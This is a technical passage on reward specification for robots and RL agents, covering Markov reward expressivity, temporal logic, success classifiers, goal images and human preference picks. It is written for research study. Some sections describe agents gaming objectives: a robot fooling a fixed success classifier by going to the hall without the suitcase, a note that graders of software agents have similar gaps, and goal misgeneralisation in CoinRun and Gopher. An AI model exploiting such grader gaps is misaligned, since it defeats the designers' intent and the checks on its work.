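They used the solver to estimate how common the failures are. The basic environment had four states and three actions, which gives 3⁴ = 81 deterministic policies, and a typical task made two of them acceptable. For each setting they drew 200 tasks at random. In nearly all settings Markov rewards could express only some of the tasks, and the share fell as the acceptable policies became more numerous or less alike. Likeness matters because a reward cannot exclude mixtures of the acceptable policies. In the chores example, AB and BA differ in both rooms, so they have the mixtures AA and BB, whereas two policies that differ in only one room have none. Real owners don't choose acceptable policies at random, so these figures don't show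 how often a reward would fail to express what an owner wants.

Abel and colleagues counted failures under a strict test, in which all acceptable policies must be equally good, and under a looser one without that requirement. Suppose the owner objects only to dusting both rooms (BB). Under the strict test, AA, AB and BA must be equally good, and by the same equation BB would then be as good as they are. Under the looser test, a reward of 1 for vacuuming in either room is enough.

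They also tested whether the solver's rewards work well for learning. A Q-learning agent moved around a small grid with a flag worth +1 and a fire worth −1, where 35% of its moves slipped sideways. Both acceptable policies were extremely cautious: next to the fire, the agent had to choose a safe direction and rely on a slip to make progress. With the solver's rewards, the agent quickly learned one of these policies. With the ordinary +1 and −1, it settled on slightly different policies. The usual rewards for the flag and the fire thus lead to a particular degree of caution, which may not be the one Alice had in mind.

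### Five conditions on preferences

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which preferences a Markov reward can represent. The preferences must satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions and one new condition.

| Condition | In plain words | A wish that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The owner can compare any two gambles over histories, even if the answer is "equally good" | "I can't weigh my privacy against a tidy hall" |
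| Transitivity | Someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z | Preferences that run in a circle |
| Independence | Someone who prefers X to Y also prefers a gamble between X and Z to one between Y and Z at the same odds | "No more than one bump per trip on average" |
| Continuity | If Y lies between X and Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y | "A faster delivery isn't worth any risk to the cat, however small" |
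| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the gap between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step | "A different chore in each room" |

Preferences meet all five conditions if and only if some Markov reward r and discount γ satisfy u(step, then history) = r(step) + γ(step) × u(history). The discount may vary from step to step, which most algorithms don't allow.

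The chores break the last condition because the owner's preference flips. The owner wants the robot to dust the hall if it has vacuumed the bedroom, and to vacuum the hall if it has dusted the bedroom. Multiplying a gap by a factor of 0 or more can shrink or close it, but can't reverse it.

The limit on bumps violates independence in a less obvious way. Suppose a careful route takes 6 minutes with one bump, a rough route takes 4 minutes with two, and a slow route takes 10 minutes with none. The owner prefers the careful route to the rough one because the rough one exceeds the limit. If a coin flip decides between the careful and slow routes, the average is 8 minutes and half a bump. If it decides between the rough and slow routes, the average is 7 minutes and one bump, which is faster and within the limit, so the owner's preference reverses. Bowling and colleagues give an abstract example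 of the same kind. People often ask for limits on averages, so independence is a stronger requirement than it seems.

Psychologists have documented that people often violate these conditions. Bowling and colleagues reply that what someone wants is distinct from how they behave in pursuing it, and their theorem assumes only that the goal is rational. This defends the theorem, but it does little to help a designer who has to work out the goal from an inconsistent person's answers.

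### Ranking the imperfect policies

Whether a Markov reward can express a task depends on what counts as expressing it. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that if a task is just one deterministic policy, some Markov reward makes that policy optimal. They consider this test too easy because training in a complex environment rarely finds the optimal policy. A reward should therefore also rank the imperfect policies that training might produce. They prove that Markov rewards fail this stricter test for almost all tasks in three families.

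A Markov reward can combine a task's objectives only as a weighted sum. Except in degenerate cases, it can't express an owner's wish for the robot to do as well as possible on whichever objective is going worst.

Markov rewards also fail to express tasks that involve caution about risk. A person may prefer a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model such caution by applying a curved function, such as the square root, to the total. The certain 5 is then worth √5, or about 2.24, while the gamble is worth half of √11, or about 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that, at least when the discount factor is 0.5 or more, no second Markov reward has totals equal to the square root of the first one's for every trajectory. A second reward can multiply all the totals by the same factor or add the same amount to each, but it cannot apply a curved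 function to them.

The remaining family concerns what the agent could do. For example, "always be able to return to the start" requires the robot to keep a way back, even if it never uses it. A designer who knows the house can write a reward that penalises each of its dead ends, but no single reward works in every house.

Whether the strict test is fair depends on how well training works. If training reliably finds the best policy, the robot's owner doesn't need the thousands of bad ones ranked correctly. If training stops early or gets stuck, the policy the owner gets depends on how the policies it can reach are ranked.

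### Temporal logic and reward machines

Two other formats can express the chore task directly. One is linear temporal logic, which builds formulas from statements about single steps, joined by "and", "or" and "not" and by the time words "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". The chore task becomes "always: after vacuuming, dust next, and after dusting, vacuum next". The agent maximises the probability that the formula is true of its whole trajectory. A goal condition is a simple formula such as "eventually, the suitcase is in the hall". If the robot must also leave it there, the formula becomes "eventually, the suitcase is always in the hall".

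A reward machine has a finite number of internal states. It changes state in response to what happens, and each change determines the reward. It needs three states for the chores: "no chore yet", "last vacuumed" and "last dusted". It gives a reward of 1 for every change between the last two. These states are the memory from the earlier repair, specified separately from the description of the house.

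In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared all 289 ordered pairs of 17 formats, including these two. One format covers another if it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can, in every environment. Reward machines cover Markov rewards, but neither temporal logic nor Markov rewards covers the other. Abel and Ho list temporal logic as more expressive than Markov rewards, but the work they cite is about reward machines, which are more expressive than Markov rewards.

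A formula is either true or false of a trajectory, so in a deterministic environment it can't rank three deterministic policies as good, better and best. It can also score rare and constant failures the same. Suppose one robot has a 0.001 chance of dropping the suitcase at every step, forever, and another drops it at every step. "Never drop the suitcase" is true with probability 0 for both. With a reward of −1 per drop and a discount factor of 0.9, the first robot's expected return is −0.01 and the second's is −10. Most owners would see a difference between these robots, though for a rule with no acceptable exceptions the formula may be closer to what they mean.

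Neither format can express every wish. For example, an owner may want at least a 50% chance of success and not care whether the chance is any higher. Subramani and colleagues prove that no method of scoring individual trajectories and averaging the scores can express this. They found no format that covers the others and is also easy to optimise with current techniques. The most general of the 17 formats is a complete ranking of all policies, which no one could write down for a real house.

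### Degrees, prices and risks

A plain goal condition has the same limits as the one-word formula "eventually". Like the 1-or-0 reward, it treats all failures the same. Packing nine shirts out of ten counts the same as packing none, and leaving the suitcase in the bedroom counts the same as dropping it down the stairs.

Costs are missing as well. Suppose one plan for getting the suitcase to its destination succeeds with probability 0.95 and costs 1,000, and another succeeds with probability 0.90 and costs 10. An agent that maximises only the chance of success chooses the plan for 1,000. It would do the same at a cost of a million. To compare the plans sensibly, it needs to know what success is worth. If success is worth v, in the same units as the costs, the expensive plan is better when

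0.95v − 1,000 > 0.90v − 10,

which means v > 19,800. A reward function includes this number, because the designer has to enter a reward for arrival and a penalty for spending. The goal condition has nowhere to put it.

Many people would rather not name v and would instead say "make it at least 90% likely, then keep it cheap". This rule selects the cheap plan. Skalse and Abate show that, except in degenerate cases, a Markov reward can't reproduce the full ranking of policies that such a rule produces. A goal with a limit can therefore be easier to state than a reward and still express something that the reward cannot.

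### Detours and half-finished goals

Rani and colleagues, whose user study compared lists of facts with score tables, also offer two propositions about the formats themselves. Their setting is deterministic, and an optimal plan for a goal is one that takes the fewest steps. Suppose the robot goes from the bedroom to the hall through the landing and the kitchen, although a door connects the bedroom directly to the hall. If both routes lead to the same final state, every goal that holds there has a shorter plan, so no goal makes the detour optimal. In their first proposition, Rani and colleagues claim that a reward can make such a detour optimal, provided the route never repeats a state.

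Their proof uses the all-zero reward, which makes every behaviour optimal, not just the detour. By their own definitions, this reward is correct but underspecified. It is a poor demonstration of the power of rewards, because an agent that receives it learns nothing about the detour.

A better reward gives 0 for the intended action in each state along the route, including ending the task in the hall, and −1 for every other action. The detour then totals 0. Any departure from it incurs at least one penalty, which the robot can't make up for later because no reward is positive, so the detour is the only optimal behaviour. The condition about repeated states matters here. If the route crosses the landing twice, first towards the kitchen and then towards the hall, the reward has to give 0 for both moves, and a robot that skips the kitchen gets no penalty. This reward also needs a separate number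 for each state and action, which the score table that Rani and colleagues define can't always provide because it adds up the scores of all true facts.

The same adding up undermines their other proposition, that a correct goal can always be turned into a correct reward by giving a fixed positive amount for each goal fact that is true when the agent ends the task. They argue that the agent then gets a reward only in states that satisfy the goal, but an agent that has achieved half of the facts gets half of the reward. Suppose the goal is "suitcase in the hall and bedroom door shut", each fact adds 10, and γ is 0.9. The robot can deliver the suitcase in one step and needs nine more to go back and shut the door. Ending the task after one step is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and ending it after ten is worth 0.9¹⁰ × 20, or about 7, so the robot leaves the door open.

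With γ = 0.95, the values are 9.5 and about 12, so the agent finishes the task. A discount factor close enough to 1 makes the proposition true in any one task of this kind, but the designer has to know how long the task takes. The standard conversion avoids this problem because it gives a reward only when the whole goal is met.

### What the extra power is worth

Expressive power helps only if the person can supply the information the format requires. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* quotes Michael Littman and others on how hard it is to assign a sensible penalty to a scuffed wall or a dropped fork. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) illustrates the work involved. The designer lists every objective of the task and asks why each one matters until only fundamental objectives are left. The designer then chooses measurable outcomes to stand in for those objectives, selects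 a subset that requires few resources, and sets weights that agree with the person's stated preferences.

The last step can rely on the owner's choices between plans, so nobody has to state a value for success. An owner who chooses the plan for 10 over the plan for 1,000 shows that success is worth less than 19,800. If the same owner would pay an extra 100 to raise the chance from 0.90 to 0.95, success is worth more than 2,000. Any value between 2,000 and 19,800 is consistent with both choices. The framework likewise produces a range of acceptable weights, and further questions are worth asking only if the ranking of two plans the robot might actually use changes within that range.

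A reward can also be tied to one environment. Abel and colleagues describe a task that can be expressed in each of two environments by a separate reward, but not in both by a single reward that depends only on the state. This is because the same action keeps the agent in place in one environment and moves it in the other. The person designing the reward therefore has to know which environment the agent will work in. A goal such as "the suitcase is in the hall" means the same even in a house the robot has never entered.

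When a robot has a single errand and the ways of doing it are harmless and use few resources, the owner gains almost nothing from a reward function and, judging by the user study, has about an even chance of getting it wrong. A reward function is easier to justify when the robot works unsupervised for months and its chores compete for time, because it will keep meeting choices that the goals leave open. Many cases between these two can be handled by a goal with a limit on resources and a minimum chance of success, and the owner can state all three without knowing how much a delivered suitcase is worth.

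## Showing the agent examples of success

A robot that sees through a camera receives only a grid of coloured pixels, so it needs some way to tell whether they show the goal, such as a suitcase in a hall. Engineers often add equipment for this. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) mention thermal cameras that track liquids and accelerometers that detect whether a door is open. Each new task needs its own setup. A person can instead show the robot photographs or other records of states in which the task is done.

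Examples of success are often easier to provide than demonstrations because they show only the result, not how to reach it. Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021) point out in *Replacing Rewards with Examples* that a person can use both arms to set up the finished state for a one-armed robot, or find pictures of that state on the internet.

### A classifier as the reward

The simplest method is to train a success classifier, a model that takes a state and returns the probability that it is a target state. The training data consist of the person's examples, labelled as successes, and states the robot reaches while acting at random, labelled as failures. The programmer then freezes the classifier and uses the logarithm of its output as the reward. A state rated 0.95 gets a reward of about −0.05, and a state rated 0.01 gets about −4.6. This reward often rises smoothly as the robot approaches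 the goal, so it gives the robot more guidance than a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the owner supplies 80 photographs of the suitcase in the hall, and the robot never leaves the bedroom during its random phase. The robot can then fool the classifier as follows:

1. All the successes show the hall's grey tiles, and all the failures show the bedroom carpet. The classifier can separate them by the floor alone, so nothing forces it to use the suitcase.
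2. During training, the robot happens to roll into the hall without the suitcase. The classifier has never seen an empty hall labelled as a failure, and it returns 0.95.
3. The reward jumps from −4.6 to −0.05, and the learning algorithm makes the actions that led there more likely.
4. Soon the robot drives to the hall every time and leaves the suitcase by the bed. The classifier no longer changes, so further training only makes this mistake more reliable.

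More photographs of the suitcase in the hall would not help, because the classifier lacks examples of failure. The programmer could add pictures of the empty hall, but the robot might then find that a large coat on the floor also scores well. According to Singh and colleagues, examples of failure rule out this exploitation only if they cover the entire state space. A grader that checks a software agent's work can have similar gaps.

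### Retraining on the agent's own states

The robot's own behaviour can supply the missing failures. Variational inverse control with events (VICE; Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) keeps training the classifier along with the policy. The algorithm runs the current policy, trains the classifier to distinguish the person's examples from the states the robot has just visited, updates the policy with the new reward, and repeats. When the robot starts visiting the empty hall, the algorithm adds those images to the failures. The floor no longer distinguishes the examples from the failures, so the classifier has to find another difference, such as the suitcase.

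The algorithm labels every state the robot visits as a failure, including the successful ones, but successful states still earn more reward. If a successful state is equally common among the examples and the robot's own states, the best possible classifier returns 0.5 for it. States that only the robot visits get values near 0.

Formally, VICE treats success as an event e and fits a model p(s, a | e = 1) of the states and actions in which it occurs. The objective is to give the person's examples the highest possible average log-probability under this model. The classifier has a fixed form,

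D(s, a) = p(s, a) / [p(s, a) + π(a|s)],

where π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy picks action a in state s. The reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to log p(s, a) − log π(a|s). The first term favours states and actions that resemble the examples, and the second keeps the policy from settling too early on one way of acting.

The designer also chooses whether the event should happen at every step, at one particular step, or at least once. If an attempt has two steps, each with an independent 50% chance of success, the chance of success at both is 25% and at one or more is 75%. "At least once", which corresponds to "eventually" in temporal logic, suits most errands better.

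Fu and colleagues tested the method in simulation. These are the average final distances from the goal over five runs with the "at least once" objective:

| Task | Success examples | Fixed classifier | VICE | True 1-or-0 reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a point through a maze, seen from above | 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Walk a four-legged robot to a spot 3 metres away | 500 | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
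| Push a cylinder with a robot arm, using images | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

With the fixed classifier, the four-legged robot ended up further from the goal than it had started. VICE outperformed the true reward on two tasks, which Fu and colleagues attribute to the gradual guidance from its classifier. But the results for the four-legged robot varied widely between runs, so VICE's lead over the true reward on that task is uncertain.

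Few people would take 10,000 photographs of a pushed cylinder. Singh and colleagues reduced the number to 80 by letting a real robot arm ask questions. At regular intervals, the arm shows the person the recent image that the classifier rates most highly and asks whether it shows success. Picking the image about which the classifier is least certain worked less well, since a robot that seeks high ratings can exploit only states that the classifier wrongly accepts. The person answered 25 to 75 questions per task, and training took between one and a half and four hours. Each success rate below comes from ten trials:

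| Task | Fixed classifier | Retraining only | Questions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book in a free slot on a shelf | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

For comparison, Singh and colleagues cite a trajectory-comparison method that needed about a thousand answers, even in simulation. Early in training, a person may also find it hard to choose between two equally bad recordings, while a yes-or-no question about an image remains easy. In a related approach, a person chooses among states the agent has reached.

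### Learning the chance of future success

Recursive classification of examples, the method that Eysenbach and colleagues propose, does without a separate reward. Its classifier C(s, a) estimates whether the task will be solved later if the robot takes action a in state s. The objective is to find the policy that maximises the discounted probability of future success. If F stands for the ratio C/(1 − C), the correct classifier satisfies

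F(now) = (1 − γ) × p(success now) + γ × expected F(next step).

If γ = 0.9 and a suitcase is in the hall and stays there, F is 1, because 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1. F is 0.9 one step before the suitcase arrives and 0.59 five steps before, the same value as with a 1-or-0 reward and a known goal test.

The algorithm has no goal test here, so it trains the classifier by pushing C towards 1 on the person's examples and towards γw/(1 + γw) on the robot's ordinary steps, where w is the classifier's own estimate of F for the next step. If γ is 0.9 and w is 1, the second target is 0.9/1.9, or about 0.47. The estimates spread backwards from the examples, much as values spread backwards from the hall in Q-learning.

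With 200 success examples per task, the method outperformed all the alternatives on seven simulated manipulation tasks. It learned to pick an object out of a bin and to hammer in a nail, while none of the other methods made progress on either task. In another test, the robot succeeded in reaching an object whose size changed every time, even though it could not recreate any of the example images. The method failed on harder tasks with camera images, and its predicted probabilities were not reliable as probabilities.

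Eysenbach and colleagues also identify a gap that affects every method of this kind. Examples of success don't determine how likely each state is to count as success. By Bayes' rule,

p(success | state) = p(state | success) × p(success) / p(state),

and the last term depends on how often the person was in that state at all, which the examples don't show. Suppose 80% of the photographs of a tidy room show things on a shelf at eye level and 20% show them on a low shelf. If the person simply uses the high shelf four times as often, the two are equally good. The usual assumption is that the person visits states as often as the robot does. A small robot that spends 90% of its shelf time at the low shelf and 10% at the high one would then compare 0.8/0.1 = 8 with 0.2/0.9 = 0.22, and conclude that the high shelf is 36 times as likely to count as success. A cautious alternative plans for the worst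 possible assumption about the person's habits. The robot then tries to reach many of the examples instead of concentrating on the easiest.

### One goal image

Many systems specify the goal with a single photograph. In the bookshelf task, the robot instead received 80 examples showing books in different slots, and it learned to use whichever free slot was nearest. A single goal image would have sent it to the same slot every time, even when another was closer.

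A robot given one goal image usually measures how far the current image is from the goal image. The crudest measure adds up the differences between corresponding pixels. Suppose a cup covers 100 of a photograph's 10,000 pixels and the robot's arm covers 1,000.

- If the cup is in the wrong place, 200 pixels change: those where it is and those where it should be. At half the brightness range each, the distance is 100.
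- If the cup is in the right place but the evening light makes every pixel 5% darker, the distance is 500.
- If the cup is in the right place but the arm is somewhere else, 2,000 pixels change by half the range, and the distance is 1,000.

By this measure, the only real failure looks closest to the goal. The robot can't change the light, but it can move its arm, so it has a strong incentive to copy the arm's pose and little incentive to move the cup.

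Requiring an exact match is even stricter, because two photographs of a real room are almost never identical. In *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025) therefore learn a form of temporal distance from the robot's own experience. This also works for laser range readings, whose geometric distances are a poor measure of progress. Another approach compares features, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes from an image. Features from a network trained on varied video should depend less on the light than raw pixels do, but the images still show the arm.

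### Planning towards a picture

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a system from Meta that measures distance this way. One network first learned from 22 million videos and images to turn video frames into features. A second network then learned to predict how those features change when a robot arm moves, using less than 62 hours of robot-arm video with no rewards or task labels. To reach a goal image, the combined system, V-JEPA 2-AC, samples 800 possible movements, predicts the result of each, and measures how far the predicted features are from the goal's. It samples the next round around the best movements, and after ten rounds the arm makes the resulting movement. The camera then takes a new picture and the search starts again. Each movement took 16 seconds to plan.

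To pick up an object and place it elsewhere, V-JEPA 2-AC needed two additional images, one with the object in the gripper and one with it near its destination, and switched between them after a fixed number of steps. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) removed these intermediate images. Their largest model, with 8 billion parameters, plans towards one image of the final state. They also tested π0.5, a robot model that takes instructions in words, made by the company Physical Intelligence.

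| Task on a real arm | V-JEPA 2-AC, image goals | RoboJEPA, one goal image | π0.5, text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp an object | 65% (cup), 25% (box) | 67% | 5% |
| Lift an object | – | 50% | 0% |
| Pick up and place | 80% (cup), 65% (box), with two extra images | 27% | 53% |

The columns aren't directly comparable, since the objects, set-ups and training differed. V-JEPA 2-AC also did better at picking up and placing than at grasping alone, although the longer task includes a grasp. Some of that difference may be chance, since each of its figures comes from only 20 trials. Still, RoboJEPA's 27% suggests that a picture of the end state leaves a difficult planning problem, which the extra images partly solved for V-JEPA 2-AC. Zholus and colleagues suspect that π0.5 failed at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in its training data, a problem that goal images avoid because they don't depend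 on vocabulary.

Making the goal image takes some work. Zholus and colleagues ran the robot through a prepared movement, placed the object by hand where the gripper could hold it, and recorded the result. An owner would have to stage the finished task with the robot in the picture. Including the arm also has a drawback, which appeared in a simulated pushing task. The arm had to begin and end in the same pose, so only the object's position distinguished the start from the goal. No model succeeded until its training had used about 10²² arithmetic operations, and success meant only that the object had moved towards its target. Models learned to bring an empty gripper to a given pose with about a hundredth as many operations.

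Other recent work improves the features. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) represents a scene as separate objects instead of a grid of patches. On four groups of simulated arm tasks, it succeeded 86.1% of the time, against 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1, a later version of Meta's model. Giving V-JEPA 2.1 a better predictor raised its rate only to 58.3%, so errors in predicting the future explain only part of the gap. V-JEPA 2.1's distance to the goal image was also a poorer guide to how far the arm still had to go. In *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn that features trained only for prediction may not retain what a robot needs for control. They trained their features to reflect physical positions and motion as well, and the robot succeeded in 87% of trials on a simulated cube task.

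Researchers can easily measure the wrong part of a goal image. In a test on a real arm in *Traj-LeWM* (2026), the new method reached the goal image in 14 of 20 trials and the older one in 10. A trial counted as a success if the arm's joints came close to their recorded angles without a collision. That is a reasonable test of control, but an owner who wants a cup moved would check where the cup ended up.

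### Pictures made from a sentence

When a photograph of the goal is hard to take, an image generator can produce one. *GIFT* (2026) gives the generator the robot's current view and asks for two side-by-side pictures of the scene, one before and one after the task in the instruction is done. The second picture becomes the goal.

A picture can look right and still be a poor goal for a robot. *Goal Images Are Control Targets* (2026) compared image editors by using their pictures as goals for two existing robot policies in simulation and measuring how well the policies performed. Gemini 3 Pro Image and GPT Image 1.5 scored highest on general picture quality, but the robots succeeded less often with their images than with those from much smaller models adapted to the task. The gap was wider for tasks with several steps. A convincing picture can get a high quality score even if it shows the object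 somewhere the robot can't reach. The editor also has to fill in details that the instruction leaves out. If the instruction asks for a cup on the table, the editor has to draw the cup in a particular spot, and the robot then aims for that spot.

Physical Intelligence limits this risk by generating pictures of only the near future. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot model that receives an instruction together with generated pictures of how the scene should soon look from several cameras. The system replaces the pictures every four seconds, or sooner if the current subtask changes. They help with details that are hard to put into words, such as how to grip a fridge door. The model folded shirts with a type of robot from which it had no folding data, and the pictures improved its performance. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for experienced human operators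 who were also folding shirts with that robot for the first time. On short new tasks, such as wiping headphones with a cloth, the model did about as well from words alone.

### The mat or the place

Suppose a person shows a robot its goal with 80 photographs of a cup on a red mat at the left end of a table. The light and the position of the robot's arm vary, but the mat never moves. The goal could be "the cup is on the mat" or "the cup is at the left end", and more photographs of the same kind would not settle which. This matters if somebody moves the mat to the right end, because the two goals then require the cup to be in different places.

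The effect of retraining on the robot's own states depends on whether the robot can move the mat. If it can't, it may never produce a state that meets one goal but not the other, and the classifier can rely on either the mat or the place. If it can, it will eventually put the cup on the mat at the right end, or beside the mat at the left end. Neither state resembles the examples, so the algorithm labels both as failures and the classifier learns to require the mat and the place together. The robot then rejects states that an owner who cared only about the mat would accept. A few photographs with the mat elsewhere would prevent this, as would a yes-or-no question from the robot if it happened to ask about the right state.

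The same ambiguity arises when an agent learns from a correct reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still ran skilfully to the right end and often passed the coin on the way. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new environment keeps its abilities but pursues a different goal that fitted its training equally well.

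In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When researchers then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Both choices fit the training, in which the target was always both yellow and a diagonal line. The designer may have wanted the agent to seek the shape, but the reward didn't distinguish shape from colour.

Randomizing the coin's position in only 2% of the CoinRun training levels made the agent miss it much less often. But small variations in position are not always enough. In a maze where the reward was cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner, and the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

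Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning and added the condition that the agent must be able to achieve the intended goal in the new situation, or quickly learn to, since otherwise the failure is one of ability. In one case, they gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which it asked the user for the values of two unknown variables and then calculated an expression. With one or three unknowns, it asked the right questions. Given "6 + 2", which has none, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. Its instructions were to give the result once all the values were known, but every example had contained a question, and Gopher followed that pattern instead.

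Later work has tried to correct the goal after training. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up named after the game, reports that an agent learned to go for the coin by continuing to train in the changed levels without any reward information. From this kind of experience, an agent can learn that the coin is no longer always at the right end of the level. Experience isn't always enough, though, because exploring the maze for longer wouldn't tell an agent whether its designer meant yellow things or lines.

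Robots that take instructions in words can fall into similar habits. In Physical Intelligence's training data, robots moved food from the fridge to the microwave and never the other way. When Ai and colleagues asked for the reverse, earlier models did poorly, because a robot that has always done one thing in a scene tends to ignore instructions to do another. π0.7 did much better, but on this task it depended on the generated pictures. The image generator was trained on web data as well as robot data, so it could draw the food going back into the fridge.

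## Choosing between end states

The photographs of a cup on a red mat did not show whether the mat or the place mattered. The person could settle this by choosing between two new pictures, one with the cup on the moved mat and one with the cup at the left end of the bare table. Choosing takes less preparation than staging a finished task, because the robot can supply the pictures from its own attempts. But the answer is useful only if the algorithm treats it as an answer to the question the person had in mind.

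### Closer, better or more important

Suppose a robot that is moving a suitcase to the hall shows its owner two photographs, one with the suitcase on the bed and one with it in the doorway. If asked which is closer to the goal, the owner will pick the doorway, but if asked which they would rather come home to, they may pick the bed, because people trip over suitcases in doorways. If the robot can't reach the hall, an algorithm that treats closeness to the goal as value will teach it to leave the suitcase in the doorway.

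People can also have preferences between goals. If the robot has time to deliver the suitcase or water the plants but not both, the owner has to say which matters more. In automated planning, a soft goal is one that a plan may leave unmet.

Most experiments in which a person chooses states are about closeness to a goal, but the wording can blur the difference between closeness and preference. *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues, 2019) describes the person's choice both as the state they prefer most and as the one closest to their goal. The two descriptions usually lead to the same choice when the person has a fixed target and the robot will eventually reach it.

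### Picking the next target

Dynamical distance learning from preferences, the method that Hartikainen and colleagues propose, divides the work between the robot and the person. The robot learns how many steps lie between any two states, and the person only says where to go. Training repeats four steps:

1. The robot makes an attempt with its current policy and records it.
2. It updates its estimates of the distances between states.
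3. At intervals, the person looks at the final states of the most recent attempts and picks one, which becomes the target.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy, with a penalty at every step equal to the estimated distance to the target.

The distance estimates need no human labels. If the robot passes the landing at step 3 of an attempt and the hall at step 8, that is one example of a distance of 5. For an attempt with states s₀ to s_T, the training loss is

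L = ½ E[(d(sᵢ, sⱼ) − (j − i))²],

where the average runs over randomly drawn pairs with i no later than j. If a second trip from the landing to the hall takes nine steps, the loss is smallest when the estimate is 7, the average of the two trips. An attempt of 200 steps contains about 20,000 such pairs.

The robot can get further than its target, which is always a state it has already reached, because it acts at random during the last tenth of each attempt. It goes to the target quickly and then explores nearby, so some attempts end a little beyond it. The person picks one of those end states as the next target.

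The estimates don't reflect the risk of failing to reach a state, because a pair of states enters the training data only if the robot visited both in the same attempt. Suppose a two-step route to the hall leaves the robot stuck at the bottom of the stairs half the time, while a safe route takes three steps. The failed trips never reach the hall, so they don't affect its estimated distance, and the risky route still counts as two steps. A robot that always moves to the state with the smallest estimate would take the risky route. Hartikainen and colleagues therefore add up the distances over the whole attempt, so that time spent far from the target counts against a route. This helps only if the network gives the bottom of the stairs a large distance, and there are no recorded trips from there to the hall to train it on. Their simulated tasks were deterministic, so they didn't test this case.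 Adding up the distances was necessary in those tasks too, for reasons the researchers say they don't fully understand.

### Ten picks for a valve

In the main experiment, a real robot hand with nine joints had to turn a valve by 180 degrees, using 32-by-32-pixel images of the valve. A human operator made ten picks in the first four hours of an eight-hour training run, and the hand learned the task. It did about as well as hands trained with a carefully designed reward or with VICE, the success-classifier method, on 20 example images. VICE required someone to turn the valve to the right position and photograph it, while each pick required only a keystroke.

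In simulation, a program chose between states in place of a person. When the task was to make a two-legged or four-legged robot move forward, the program always picked the state that was furthest forward. The method used 100 picks for each moving robot and one for balancing a pole on a cart. On every task except a one-legged hopper, it learned faster and ended up performing better than an earlier method that used 750 comparisons of video clips. However, the earlier method used a less efficient learning algorithm, and the run for the four-legged robot was unfinished when the paper appeared. Moving forward also has no end state, so the researchers treated it as reaching the furthest point possible in one attempt.

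These picks carried very little information, since a choice among k options carries at most log₂(k) bits. In simulation k was 5, so each pick carried at most 2.32 bits and 100 picks at most 232. On the real hand, the operator chose among ten final states and the current target, so ten picks carried at most 10 × log₂(11), or about 34.6 bits. That is enough to specify the valve's position to the nearest degree, which takes 8.5 bits, but far too little to specify the target image, whose 3,072 numbers take up 24,576 bits at eight bits each. The operator only had to select an image that the camera had already recorded.

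A pick carries less information when the algorithm can predict it. If the algorithm gave one of five states a 90% chance of being picked and the others 2.5% each, a pick would carry about 0.67 bits on average. Once the robot is making steady progress, many picks are probably this predictable.

### Which of two states is closer

Dynamical distance learning uses each pick only until the next one replaces it. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) describes Human Guided Exploration, or HuGE, which instead trains a model on all the answers so far. People see two states and the goal, and say which state is closer to the goal. The model then estimates a distance d(s, g) from any state s to the goal g, including states nobody has judged.

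It learns from the answers through the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. The chance that a person calls s₁ closer than s₂ is

P = e^(−d(s₁, g)) / [e^(−d(s₁, g)) + e^(−d(s₂, g))],

and the training loss is −log P(the answer given), summed over all answers. (The formula that Torne and colleagues print lacks the minus signs in the exponents, although they use d as a distance.) If the model puts two states at distances 2 and 3, an answer that calls the first one closer adds 0.31 to the loss and the opposite answer adds 1.31, so surprising answers change the model more.

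If eight out of ten people call the first state closer, the loss is smallest when the distances differ by ln(8/2), or about 1.39. This difference measures how consistently people tell the two states apart, not metres or steps. Adding 5 to every distance would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone can't show whether any state is good enough for the robot to stop.

### Answers that only steer

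Torne and colleagues use the learned distance only to decide where the robot explores, although the next step would usually be to turn it into a reward and train the robot to maximise it. HuGE draws a state the robot has already visited, with probability proportional to e^(−αd), where d is the learned distance, and sends the robot there to act at random for a while. With α = 1, three states at distances 1, 2 and 4 are drawn with probabilities of about 71%, 26% and 3.5%. A smaller α makes the probabilities more equal, which suits unreliable answers.

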